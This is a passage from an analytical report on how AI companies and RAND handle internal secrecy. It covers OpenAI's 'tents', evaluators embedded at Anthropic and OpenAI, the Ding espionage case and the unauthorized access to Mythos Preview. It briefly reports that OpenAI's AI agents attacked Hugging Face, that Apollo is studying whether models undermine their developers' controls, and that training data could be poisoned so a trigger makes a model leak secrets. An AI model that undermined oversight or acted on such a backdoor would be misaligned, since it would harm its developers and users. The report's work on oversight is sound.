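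The CIA also had protections that a company would struggle to match. Everyone in the group held a Top Secret clearance, and DevLAN was cut off from the internet. A company that sells access to its models has to run them on systems that customers can reach. It may also employ far more people, including many who could not get a clearance. The Vault 7 case therefore helps in judging the danger from insiders but shows very little about how such a group would withstand outside hackers.

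A theft would also harm an AI company differently. The CIA's tools lost much of their value once foreign governments could recognize them. A stolen training technique would still work for the company that invented it, but the company would lose its lead over whoever now had the technique. A rival could use it for years and would have good reason to keep quiet, so the company could not count on discovering the theft the way the CIA did.

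## How AI companies restrict knowledge among their own staff

AI companies publish a fair amount about how they protect model weights but very little about which employees may know what. Most of the public detail about their internal compartments is patchy and comes from unnamed staff who talked to newspapers.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August 2023 that the company had begun to share its "compute multipliers" only with people who needed them. These techniques get more out of the same computing power. Few employees could then leak every technique, although more could leak one. Amodei compared this to how intelligence agencies and resistance cells work. He still thought a government would probably succeed if it made stealing Anthropic's model weights a top priority. Anthropic adopted this practice early, when it was much smaller, and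 may work differently now.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that some of the industry's secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of a few lines of code. A company can protect a secret that short only by limiting who learns it.

In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Executives told the staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI did not reveal security breach in 2023*, which relied on a New York Times story. Compartments would have helped, because a hacker who got into one team's discussions could not have read everyone else's.

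### Strawberry and the tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had adopted a system called "information tenting". According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), employees can work on a project only if they have been read in to it, and the restrictions cover code, data and conversations.

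The best-known example is o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and developed under the codename Strawberry. Only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in communal office spaces, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, so they had to know who else at the table was cleared before talking about it over lunch. Intelligence officers rely on databases to check who is cleared.

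OpenAI also blocked its internal systems from connecting to the internet without explicit approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* describes this as a way to keep model weights from leaking. Accounts differ on how far the isolation went. SiliconANGLE reports that parts of the company's infrastructure were physically cut off from outside networks, while City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that sensitive projects, including Strawberry, were developed in isolated, offline environments. The isolation probably didn't extend to the whole company, since OpenAI has to serve customers over the internet.

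A spokesperson told the Financial Times that OpenAI was "investing heavily" in security and privacy, and the company denied that any specific incident had prompted the changes. The description of the tents and the complaints about them come from the unnamed people.

One of those people said that access "got very tight – you either had everything or nothing". A researcher who needed a single result from Strawberry apparently had to join the whole project or do without. The same person said OpenAI later gave more people access to only the parts they needed. The Pentagon does much the same when it divides a special access program into sub-compartments. Smaller tents are better for collaboration and limit what one insider can take, but somebody has to set each boundary and move it as the research changes. According to all the reports, tenting slowed work across teams, but nobody has published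 a measurement of how much.

The Strawberry tent seems to have kept the method secret but not the project. In July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the first version of o1, Reuters described Strawberry from an internal document. Its source said that how the system worked was a closely held secret even inside the company. The F-117 followed roughly the same pattern, since its existence leaked long before its shape. But the aircraft's shape stayed secret for years, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable reasoning model and described how it was trained in January 2025, about four months after o1's release. By then, competitors had learned from o1's release that this kind of training worked.

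According to SiliconANGLE, DeepSeek's release also led OpenAI to tighten its restrictions faster. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If that accusation is right, tents would not have prevented the distillation, because anyone with an account can collect a model's answers without learning anything from the company's staff.

Government compartments need an outsider's approval and lapse unless they are renewed, but no public account of tenting describes either rule. The accounts also do not explain whether the people who test a model for danger are automatically read in to the project that produced it. If they are not, OpenAI could repeat the Pentagon's mistake with the A-12's cost analysts.

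### What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have published

Anthropic described its security most fully in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It listed more than 100 controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a large file, the limit slows down a thief copying them and makes the theft easier to catch. Anthropic did not design these controls to stop the most capable state hackers or insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights, the group Snowden and Schulte most resembled.

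Google DeepMind's 2024 safety framework included a security level at which nobody outside the core research team could access the raw weights unilaterally, with exceptions for business need. Its 2025 versions refer instead to RAND's security levels. In February 2025, Meta committed to limiting access to a core research team if a model reached its "high" risk threshold, and to a small number of experts if it reached the "critical" threshold.

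All these commitments mainly concern who can access a model. They would not stop a member of the core team from explaining a training technique to a friend at another company. Google DeepMind has, however, restricted what it shares through publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, from interviews with current and former staff, that the company was waiting six months to publish generative AI papers it considered strategic. The delay keeps results from competitors but lets colleagues use them, so it hinders collaboration less than a tent does.

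Even the weights are less secure than these documents might suggest. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) gives the main finding that neither company is adequately protected against state-backed attacks. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five levels for protecting weights. That is enough to keep out criminal gangs but not a skilled government team. Tents are a poor substitute for keeping such a team out, though they can limit what it finds after it breaks in.

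### The Google engineer

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Between May 2022 and the spring of 2023 he copied more than a thousand files about the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train AI models. Meanwhile, he was working with Chinese technology companies, and he founded one.

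According to the indictment, Ding pasted text from Google's files into the Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Google's systems did not flag the uploads at the time. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office door to make it look as though he was at work. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, and Ding told an investigator that he had only wanted a record of his own work. The company found the earlier copying after it learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a startup.

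Ding worked on software for running AI models on graphics chips, so he had a need to know part of what he took. But the files also covered Google's own chips and the system that coordinates thousands of them, and compartments with separate access lists might have kept him out of much of that material. They would not have stopped him from copying what his own job required. To prevent that, Google needed to notice the uploads sooner, and comparing badge records with travel would also have helped.

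The case also gives companies a legal reason to limit access. American law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had left the documents open to thousands of employees. The jury rejected this defense, but a company that can produce a short access list will have less trouble answering it.

### The contractor and Mythos Preview

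Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and offered it only to selected organizations because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a few members of a private online group had been using the model since the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models and got in with the help of the contractor's access. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems.

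The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could cut off their access, which a company cannot do once its weights are stolen. They reportedly avoided using the model for hacking. A criminal group might have behaved differently and would probably not have told a journalist.

More tents among Anthropic's own researchers would not have prevented this, because the weak point was at a contractor. But the basic rule of a compartment probably would have, since it requires the system to check each person against a list for that particular secret. Anthropic had chosen which organizations could use Mythos Preview, but a person with legitimate access to other Anthropic models seems to have got around that restriction by working out where to find it. AI companies use contractors heavily for testing and for producing training data, and would do well to put contractors' employees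 through the same approval as their own staff, as the Pentagon does.

### Evaluators with desks inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began giving a few outsiders access to check whether the companies' safety claims were true.

Outside groups had tested models for years, usually just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, points out that a company's own staff may use a model long before the public does, and that much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. The paper's main example is an attack that OpenAI's AI agents carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose early in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

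After details of that attack came out, Anthropic said it would bring in evaluators, and on September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators "employee-like access". On October 15 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work. Anthropic reasoned that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive. It would instead show the evidence to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. It also wanted evaluators who held no equity in the company.

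Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In government terms, they are cross-briefed. METR's staff also bring some security benefit. Earlier in the year, one of them spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

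OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The access is narrower and varies by group. Apollo Research (2026) reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* that it has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' controls and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR is to look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. He thought Goodfire's role, mostly helping OpenAI's own researchers see what happens inside a model, looked a lot like contract work.

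Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public terms of access. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their unedited reasoning. They can also see selected internal tests and many records from past training. Transluce says this is not "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves each person and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused and how those decisions affected its conclusions.

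Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. Apollo's evaluators may speak freely with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this kind of work existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships.

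Von Arx's point is strong because an evaluator who can see only the records in an agreed scope may not know whom to ask about the rest, a problem the FBI also had before September 11. Apollo has said that the terms fall short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

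### Who controls the reports

Outside reviewers' right to publish has improved in the past year. In November 2025, OpenAI required outside testers to sign nondisclosure agreements and submit their work for written approval, as it explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Sample contract terms treated any output of an unreleased model as confidential. Anthropic had a similar power over earlier reviews. It could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, but it made no redactions.

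*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that under the October arrangement Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require some redactions. Three weeks later, METR published a large assessment of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw scores for unreleased models and internal training figures and talked to researchers, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

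METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it described the important ones in a table. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. He may well be right, since a description of what sped up the research could itself be an algorithmic insight. But readers, like Joan Pruitt with her sanitized summary, cannot judge the sources behind the conclusion they are given.

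They did learn something they would not have learned from the company. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that its overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

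OpenAI keeps more control. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion. It cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The inspector general objected to letting an A-12 contractor control its overseers' notes, and the same objection applies here.

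Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the public has no other way to learn about those models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can bring disputes to it. This resembles the reporting on a waived special access program, except that the committee belongs to the organization it oversees.

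OpenAI can also delay the publication of evaluators' findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September include a period to fix problems before evaluators publish, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes disclosure periods among its protocols. A short delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. It is harder to defend when the finding is about how fast the company is progressing, because staff may already be using the next model by the time the public reads it.

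The evaluators also create a security risk, especially METR, because it works with both companies. Someone who had seen two competitors' research would be a better target for a spy than almost any employee of either. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, and METR could also send different people to each company. Separate teams would protect the secrets better, but nobody on either team could notice if both companies had made the same mistake.

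## RAND's design for compartments in AI research

AI companies have published very little about how they divide up research secrets, so the most detailed public design comes from outside the industry. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND describe five levels of protection for algorithmic insights. They designed each insight security level (ISL) to stop a more capable class of attacker than the level below it, and they make compartments stricter at every step from ISL2 to ISL5. They describe what a company would probably have to do to keep a given insight from a given kind of attacker, but they do not say which insights a company should protect.

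The design extends the security levels for model weights in RAND (2024). That study left out model architecture, partly because architecture is harder to protect. An engineer can memorize it, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. In April 2025, the *Security Forecast* from AI 2027, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, split the levels into one scale for weights and another for secrets. The 2026 design makes much the same division.

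### Small secrets with large value

Unlike a weights file, an insight spreads through code, documents, slides, chat messages and people's memories, and even a very valuable one can be small. Participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, could leak through a chat at a party or an overheard phone call.

Some insights are also easy to infer from the finished product. Competitors could work out the idea of a reasoning model from seeing one in use, while a subtle training trick might leave no trace. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that companies also consider how long an insight will stay valuable. Rivals may discover one technique within weeks and take years to find another. If a company builds a strict compartment around a secret that will last only a few more weeks, it will probably lose more from the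 delays than it gains.

The longer-lived secrets can be very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who lacks the chips and engineers to use a stolen technique could still sell it to someone better equipped. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, and there are probably many more cases that aren't public.

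### Twenty experts and 44 attack routes

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended and another ten took part remotely in their own time. They rated how feasible each attack would be for each class of attacker and how well various defenses would work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues compared the two sets of ratings to find where a draft level was too weak or stricter than necessary. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, read about past espionage and AI breakthroughs, and asked people at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, to comment on the draft.

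Most of the participants were security specialists. RAND counted four experts in security engineering, four in security leadership and three in attacks that use human sources, but only one in AI research and one in AI safety. The group was much better able to judge how a spy would get in than how much a laboratory would lose by keeping its researchers apart. Outsiders also cannot check the ratings, because the appendix to which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers for the full scores does not contain them.

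The study lists 44 routes by which an attacker could get an insight, and 38 of them come from the earlier work on weights. They range from stolen passwords and unpatched software to bribery, tampered hardware and a military takeover of the building. Five of the six new routes exploit the fact that people can see, hear and remember an insight:

- An attacker reads a screen over someone's shoulder.
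- An attacker watches or listens from outside the building.
- An attacker hides a camera or microphone inside it.
- A former employee passes on what they remember.
- An attacker draws a secret out of a researcher in a conversation that seems innocent, which intelligence officers call elicitation.

The remaining new route is to poison a model's training data so that a certain phrase or date later triggers the model to leak secrets.

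Some of these attacks are easy. In tests at 46 companies in 2016, people hired to look for sensitive information on screens and desks succeeded in 91 percent of attempts. The workshop's experts thought even an amateur could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems or a talkative former employee. They worried most about human sources, including employees who never realize they have revealed anything sensitive.

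### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by what they can spend on a single operation. It calls these classes operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and matches each to the security level with the same number. The spending figures are rough upper limits.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
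| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 specialists in hacking, human sources and physical operations | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Several years | $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

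RAND groups insiders with criminal gangs in OC3 because stopping either takes about the same investment. The fit is awkward, since a disgruntled researcher has far less money than a gang but may already have the secret. Manning, Snowden, Teixeira and Schulte would all belong in OC3. An employee planted or recruited by a foreign intelligence service is more dangerous because a state can supply training, money and equipment. RAND's main defense against planted employees comes at ISL4.

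Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a system at ISL1 to ISL4 can "likely" stop the class of attacker its level is meant to stop. For ISL5, they write only that someone "could plausibly" claim that it stops most top-priority operations by the strongest states.

### Dr. Chen's question

The clearest part of the study follows a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who works on training data at a company called FrontierOrg. Another team has developed a secret training recipe that matches competitors' results with much less computing power. To decide which data to prioritize next, Chen needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

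If the company has almost no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. She gets her answer quickly, but an attacker who breaks into her account, or the account of anyone else in the channel, gets a secret worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

ISL1 adds encrypted communications, stronger logins and software that looks for intruders, but no compartments. Chen can open the other team's files and read the recipe, and her work hardly suffers. An attacker who controls her account can also read the recipe and everything else employees can open.

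At ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Chen asks her manager, who passes the request to the head of the training team. The head sends back a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. An attacker in Chen's account now gets the summary and her own team's files but not the recipe. Chen has to wait for two managers, and she can no longer check the summary against the original. Access depends on the managers' judgment, much as access to ordinary classified documents depends on whoever holds them. Managers may refuse a reasonable request out of caution, or send the whole file because they are busy.

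ISL3 turns this habit into formal compartments. The training recipe goes in a compartment called ALPINE and Chen's data work in one called SUMMIT, codewords that reveal nothing about the contents. The company's login system enforces an access list for each compartment. Members sign a separate nondisclosure agreement for each compartment and receive training in its rules. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place the access lists at ISL2 in their overview but at ISL3 in the detailed version. ISL3 makes more sense, since ISL2 is supposed to be informal.

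These arrangements resemble SCI practice most closely. The briefing, signature and list amount to a read-in, and Chen again depends on a sanitized summary. ALPINE's owner must authorize her request, and an ALPINE researcher must write an answer that leaves out the recipe's techniques and settings. The answer travels through a channel that records every transfer between compartments. Because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before, the transfer also sets off an alert.

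An attacker who controls only Chen's account gets about as much at ISL3 as at ISL2. ISL3 mainly adds protection against an attacker who tries to go further. Using her account to request material from one compartment after another would leave a record and might set off an alarm. In this example, the largest improvement comes at ISL2, the cheapest level that uses compartments.

Chen has to wait for the sanitized summary, and it may also mislead her. It might include the finding that the recipe works best with more computer code in the data but omit that the team had tested this only on small models. She could then spend a large budget on the wrong data, and perhaps nobody in ALPINE would know what she had concluded. The summary may also be worth stealing, because RAND counts new ways of choosing training data as algorithmic insights.

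ISL3 also includes measures that would have helped in the earlier leaks. It bans personal devices and nearly all removable media from this work, and it uses software to look for unusual behavior by employees and system administrators. Administrators receive special rights for a particular task, and these expire automatically. That might have stopped Schulte if the expiry had also closed open sessions.

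Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can probably start on all of this now, since defense contractors already work under similar rules. But ISL3 also requires a company to meet the third level for protecting weights. In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated that no company had reached that level. The security reviews that leaked in December 2026 placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it. A company can therefore run its compartments (which OpenAI calls "tents") well and still fall short of ISL3 because its computers are too easy to break into.

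### Separate keys and separate buildings

At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys. Two members of ALPINE must approve Chen's request. The system puts a hidden mark on her copy of the summary, so that investigators could trace a leak to her, and re-encrypts the copy with SUMMIT's keys. Software then tracks the information into any document she writes from it and limits where she can send that document. Government rules similarly require classification markings to be carried forward into new documents. Over a few years, a large share of SUMMIT's own work could pick up restrictions from other compartments, as the NSA's reports on bin Laden did before September 11.

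An attacker with complete control of SUMMIT's servers could learn something about ALPINE from Chen's summary, which is stored there, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exaggerate when they say the attacker would learn nothing. But the attacker could not open the recipe, even with an administrator's powers. The NSA's shared servers had no such barrier against Snowden.

The other ISL4 measures affect researchers' daily lives much more. The company keeps its most sensitive work on systems with no internet connection and shields some rooms against radio signals. Researchers need approval for foreign travel, must disclose relationships that could expose them to pressure, and are searched when they leave secure areas. People with SCI access already follow some similar rules, but most AI researchers do not.

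At ISL4, RAND suggests planting "canary traps", slightly different versions of a secret that show who leaked it. An altered sentence in a memo is harmless, but RAND also mentions altered training recipes and settings. A researcher who trusted a false setting could waste an expensive experiment, and the study does not discuss how a company would prevent that.

At ISL5, ALPINE and SUMMIT work in separate, shielded buildings, and nobody may belong to both. Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. She sends her request to an administrative office whose staff may handle the paperwork but not the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a storage device that the company wipes afterwards. If the answer raises another question, Chen has to start again. RAND does not estimate how long a round would take, but it would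 probably take days, whereas a Slack message took minutes.

An attacker who takes over SUMMIT's whole network gets Chen's summary but has no electronic route to ALPINE. Getting the recipe would require a separate operation, such as recruiting someone who works there. The best argument for ISL5 is that a spy agency that wanted everything would have to run such an operation for each compartment, so its costs would rise with the number of compartments.

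RAND takes several ISL5 measures directly from the government. Buildings must meet SCIF construction standards, and only people with clearances, or an equivalent check, may work on certain insights. Foreign nationals would have no routine access. Staff may have to live on site, as the scientists at Los Alamos did. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) likewise argues that clearances, or something like them, could help AI companies divide up sensitive work.

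In some ways ISL5 is stricter than the government system it copies. The government lets some analysts and officials belong to several compartments at once, but ISL5 forbids this for the most sensitive compartments. RAND's strictest rules also allow no exceptions, even when a critical system fails. The design has no equivalent of ODNI's procedure for emergency disclosures.

The study also leaves out most of the oversight that surrounds government compartments. ISL2 includes protection for whistleblowers who report security concerns, and at ISL4 independent testers try to break into each compartment. But nobody outside the company has to approve a compartment, decide whether it is still necessary or check the research inside it. These omissions are understandable because RAND limited the study to preventing leaks. Still, a company could meet every requirement of ISL5 and repeat the Navy's mistake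 with the A-12, where the analysts who could have recognized the program's trouble had no access to it.

### Whether the protection is worth its cost

The experts largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2. They also agreed that companies need compartments to protect insights and that insiders and human sources are among the main dangers. They disagreed mostly about the measures at higher levels.

Some cybersecurity experts doubted that shielded rooms, soundproofing and special buildings were necessary or worth the money. Most experts from the intelligence community considered them essential against foreign governments. The two groups may disagree because cybersecurity staff see simple attacks succeed every week, while intelligence officers know about operations that never become public. Many national security experts told RAND for its 2024 study that the public never hears about the vast majority of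 the most sophisticated state attacks. If they are right, published cases make expensive physical defenses look less useful than they are. But a company that shields its meeting rooms before dealing with careless talk at conferences is spending its money in the wrong order.

According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the experts who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be a heavy burden on productivity, and those who emphasized the burden generally accepted that the threat was real. They disagreed about whether the benefits would justify the burden for a particular organization. RAND leaves that choice to each company, but a company will mainly consider its own losses. If a stolen insight helped someone build a dangerous model, most of the harm would fall on other people. A company might therefore sensibly choose ISL2 for an insight that its government would want at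 ISL4. Officials could demand too much security, because they would not bear the effects of slower research.

The 2024 study reported a similar disagreement about model weights. Some experts thought weights could be secure only if the number of people with access fell to a few dozen at most, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND's partial solution was to let researchers use a model through software that makes copying the weights difficult. This works much less well for insights, because a researcher can hardly improve a training technique without understanding it.

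### Researchers who need several compartments

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues admit that the ban on belonging to more than one top compartment is "particularly challenging" in AI, because researchers often need to combine insights from different areas. They advise companies to organize the work so that this need arises as rarely as possible. A company could probably do that only if it knew in advance which ideas would turn out to be connected. The 9/11 Commission made the same objection to need-to-know in intelligence.

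RAND suggests that a company might separate new model architectures from methods for processing training data. Elsewhere, it lists the 2022 "Chinchilla" result as a valuable insight. That result showed that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little data for the computing power they used. Researchers had to vary model size and the amount of data together to discover this. A strict boundary between architecture and data would slow such discoveries, and a company might never know which ones it had missed.

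Technology could remove part of the problem. At ISL3, RAND recommends systems that assemble secret components only while a job is running and then remove access to the result. A training run could then use ALPINE's recipe and SUMMIT's data without any researcher having read both. This should work reasonably well when the run succeeds. When it fails, someone usually has to examine the recipe, data and code together, which requires access to several compartments. Having a small group of troubleshooters with that access seems safer than having no plan for failures, but ISL5 would not allow such a group for the top compartments.

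Nobody can yet say how much research would be lost under any of these levels, because they rest on expert judgment and RAND has not tested them in a working laboratory. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the levels as a "center of mass" of opinion and expect to revise them as companies gain experience. The estimates are also getting old, since the workshop took place more than a year before publication.

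RAND advises companies that may need ISL4 or ISL5 to start planning early, because the buildings and the vetting can take years. Meanwhile, they could try ISL3 on one or two projects. If they recorded how long requests like Chen's took, how often people gave up on them and how often a summary misled someone, they would have better evidence of how much compartments hinder research than the workshop could provide.

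## Frontier AI inside the government's classified system

AI companies have already put their models on the government's classified networks. In 2025 OpenAI brought the weights of one of its reasoning models to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, so that scientists could run the model on the laboratory's own supercomputer. The Pentagon usually gets its models through cloud services. German (2026) reports in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that Anthropic's Claude was one of the few language models allowed on the Pentagon's classified networks, and that Palantir and Amazon Web Services ran the secure software and servers for it. In early 2026 Anthropic demanded assurances that its models would not power domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by barring federal agencies and contractors from doing business with the company.

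In late February, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud, not on equipment in the field. OpenAI operates its own safety filters, and some of its engineers and safety researchers have clearances so they can help the government and watch for problems. Military intelligence agencies such as the NSA cannot use the models without a new agreement.

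These terms give OpenAI more control over its product than most defense contractors have, but very few people at the company can check what the Pentagon does with it. Employees with clearances cannot describe a classified use to uncleared colleagues. The government may also regard a company's control as a danger. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models threatened security.

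### An assistant that has read everything

A compartment limits who can read a document, but a language model trained on that document may reveal its contents to anyone who uses the model, because the model's weights contain no access list. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who runs the software company Unstructured, told German that "compartmentalization goes out the window" if every analyst's assistant knows all of an agency's secrets. An analyst working on Iraq could then ask for the real names of American agents in Asia.

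A well-trained assistant would probably refuse that request, but other leaks are harder to prevent. Suppose Joan Pruitt, the fictional analyst who follows a foreign missile plant, has access only to intercepts, but her assistant was trained on both intercepts and reports from human sources. When she asks how many missiles the plant will make next year, the assistant gives a higher figure than her intercepts justify. She asks why, and it mentions something an engineer heard at a meeting. Even if it refuses to explain, she can infer from the figure that somebody has better information about the plant.

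Training also makes a secret difficult to withdraw. An agency can easily delete a report from a database, but to reliably remove the report's influence from a model, it usually has to retrain the model without it. The agency would also have to decide how to mark the weights. The cautious choice is to give them the highest classification and every compartment found in the training data, but then everyone who used the model would need access to every one of those compartments.

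"Feed it enough, it knows too much," Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, told German. But withholding secrets also causes a problem, because an assistant with too little information cannot do its job. Agencies would gain most from a model in the cases where their access rules restrict what it can read. In 2001, for example, an assistant with access to the files of the CIA, the NSA and the FBI might have found within minutes that Khalid al-Mihdhar was in the United States.

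### Separate models and filtered searches

An agency could give each compartment its own model. Engineers would train a separate copy of a commercial model on each compartment's documents and let only that compartment's members use it. A model cannot reveal a document it was never given. But Pruitt's model would have only the intercepts, and the model for human sources would have only the agents' reports, so neither could detect that the intercepts and the reports rested on the word of the same boastful director. Small compartments may also have too few documents for useful training, and engineers would have to repeat the training for every compartment whenever a better commercial model came out.

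The companies that German describes keep secrets out of the weights. They use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents when someone asks a question. Engineers first divide the documents into passages and convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When Pruitt types a question, the software finds passages with similar meanings in a library that she has permission to use. It gives those passages to the model, which writes an answer from them. Many secure systems erase the question and the answer at the end of the session.

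The software has to check permissions before the model sees anything. If it mistakenly retrieves a report from the agent in the missile plant, Pruitt gets a summary that includes the agent's information but never sees the report or its markings. Ron Wilcom, who works for a government contractor, warns in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* that such a summary is itself a leak. The leak could also go unreported, since neither Pruitt nor her security officer would have an obvious reason to suspect it.

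Wilcom would put all the passages into one index and tag each with its classification, compartments and source. He dislikes separate libraries because they duplicate data and lose context. A single index is more convenient, but it puts every compartment behind one software filter. A wrong tag could expose a passage to thousands of people, and an administrator who could change the filter could get into compartments without searching colleagues' drives, the method Snowden used. Agencies could reasonably use one index for ordinary classified documents and keep separate libraries for their narrowest compartments.

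Either way, a filtered search misses connections between compartments. It helps Pruitt use what she could already read, but it cannot show her that the CIA has a source inside the plant. Under the rule in Directive 501, the software could show her that a relevant report exists and whom to ask for it, unless the agency has an exemption. People briefed on several compartments could use an assistant to search them together and then write sanitized summaries for everyone else. But a spy who took over one of their accounts could search those compartments much faster than before.

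These systems can at least keep better records than SIPRNet did. Wilcom recommends logging each question, who asked it, which documents the system retrieved and which filters it applied. Many of the people who recommend these systems also sell them, so an agency should test how often the filters fail.

### Agents as account holders

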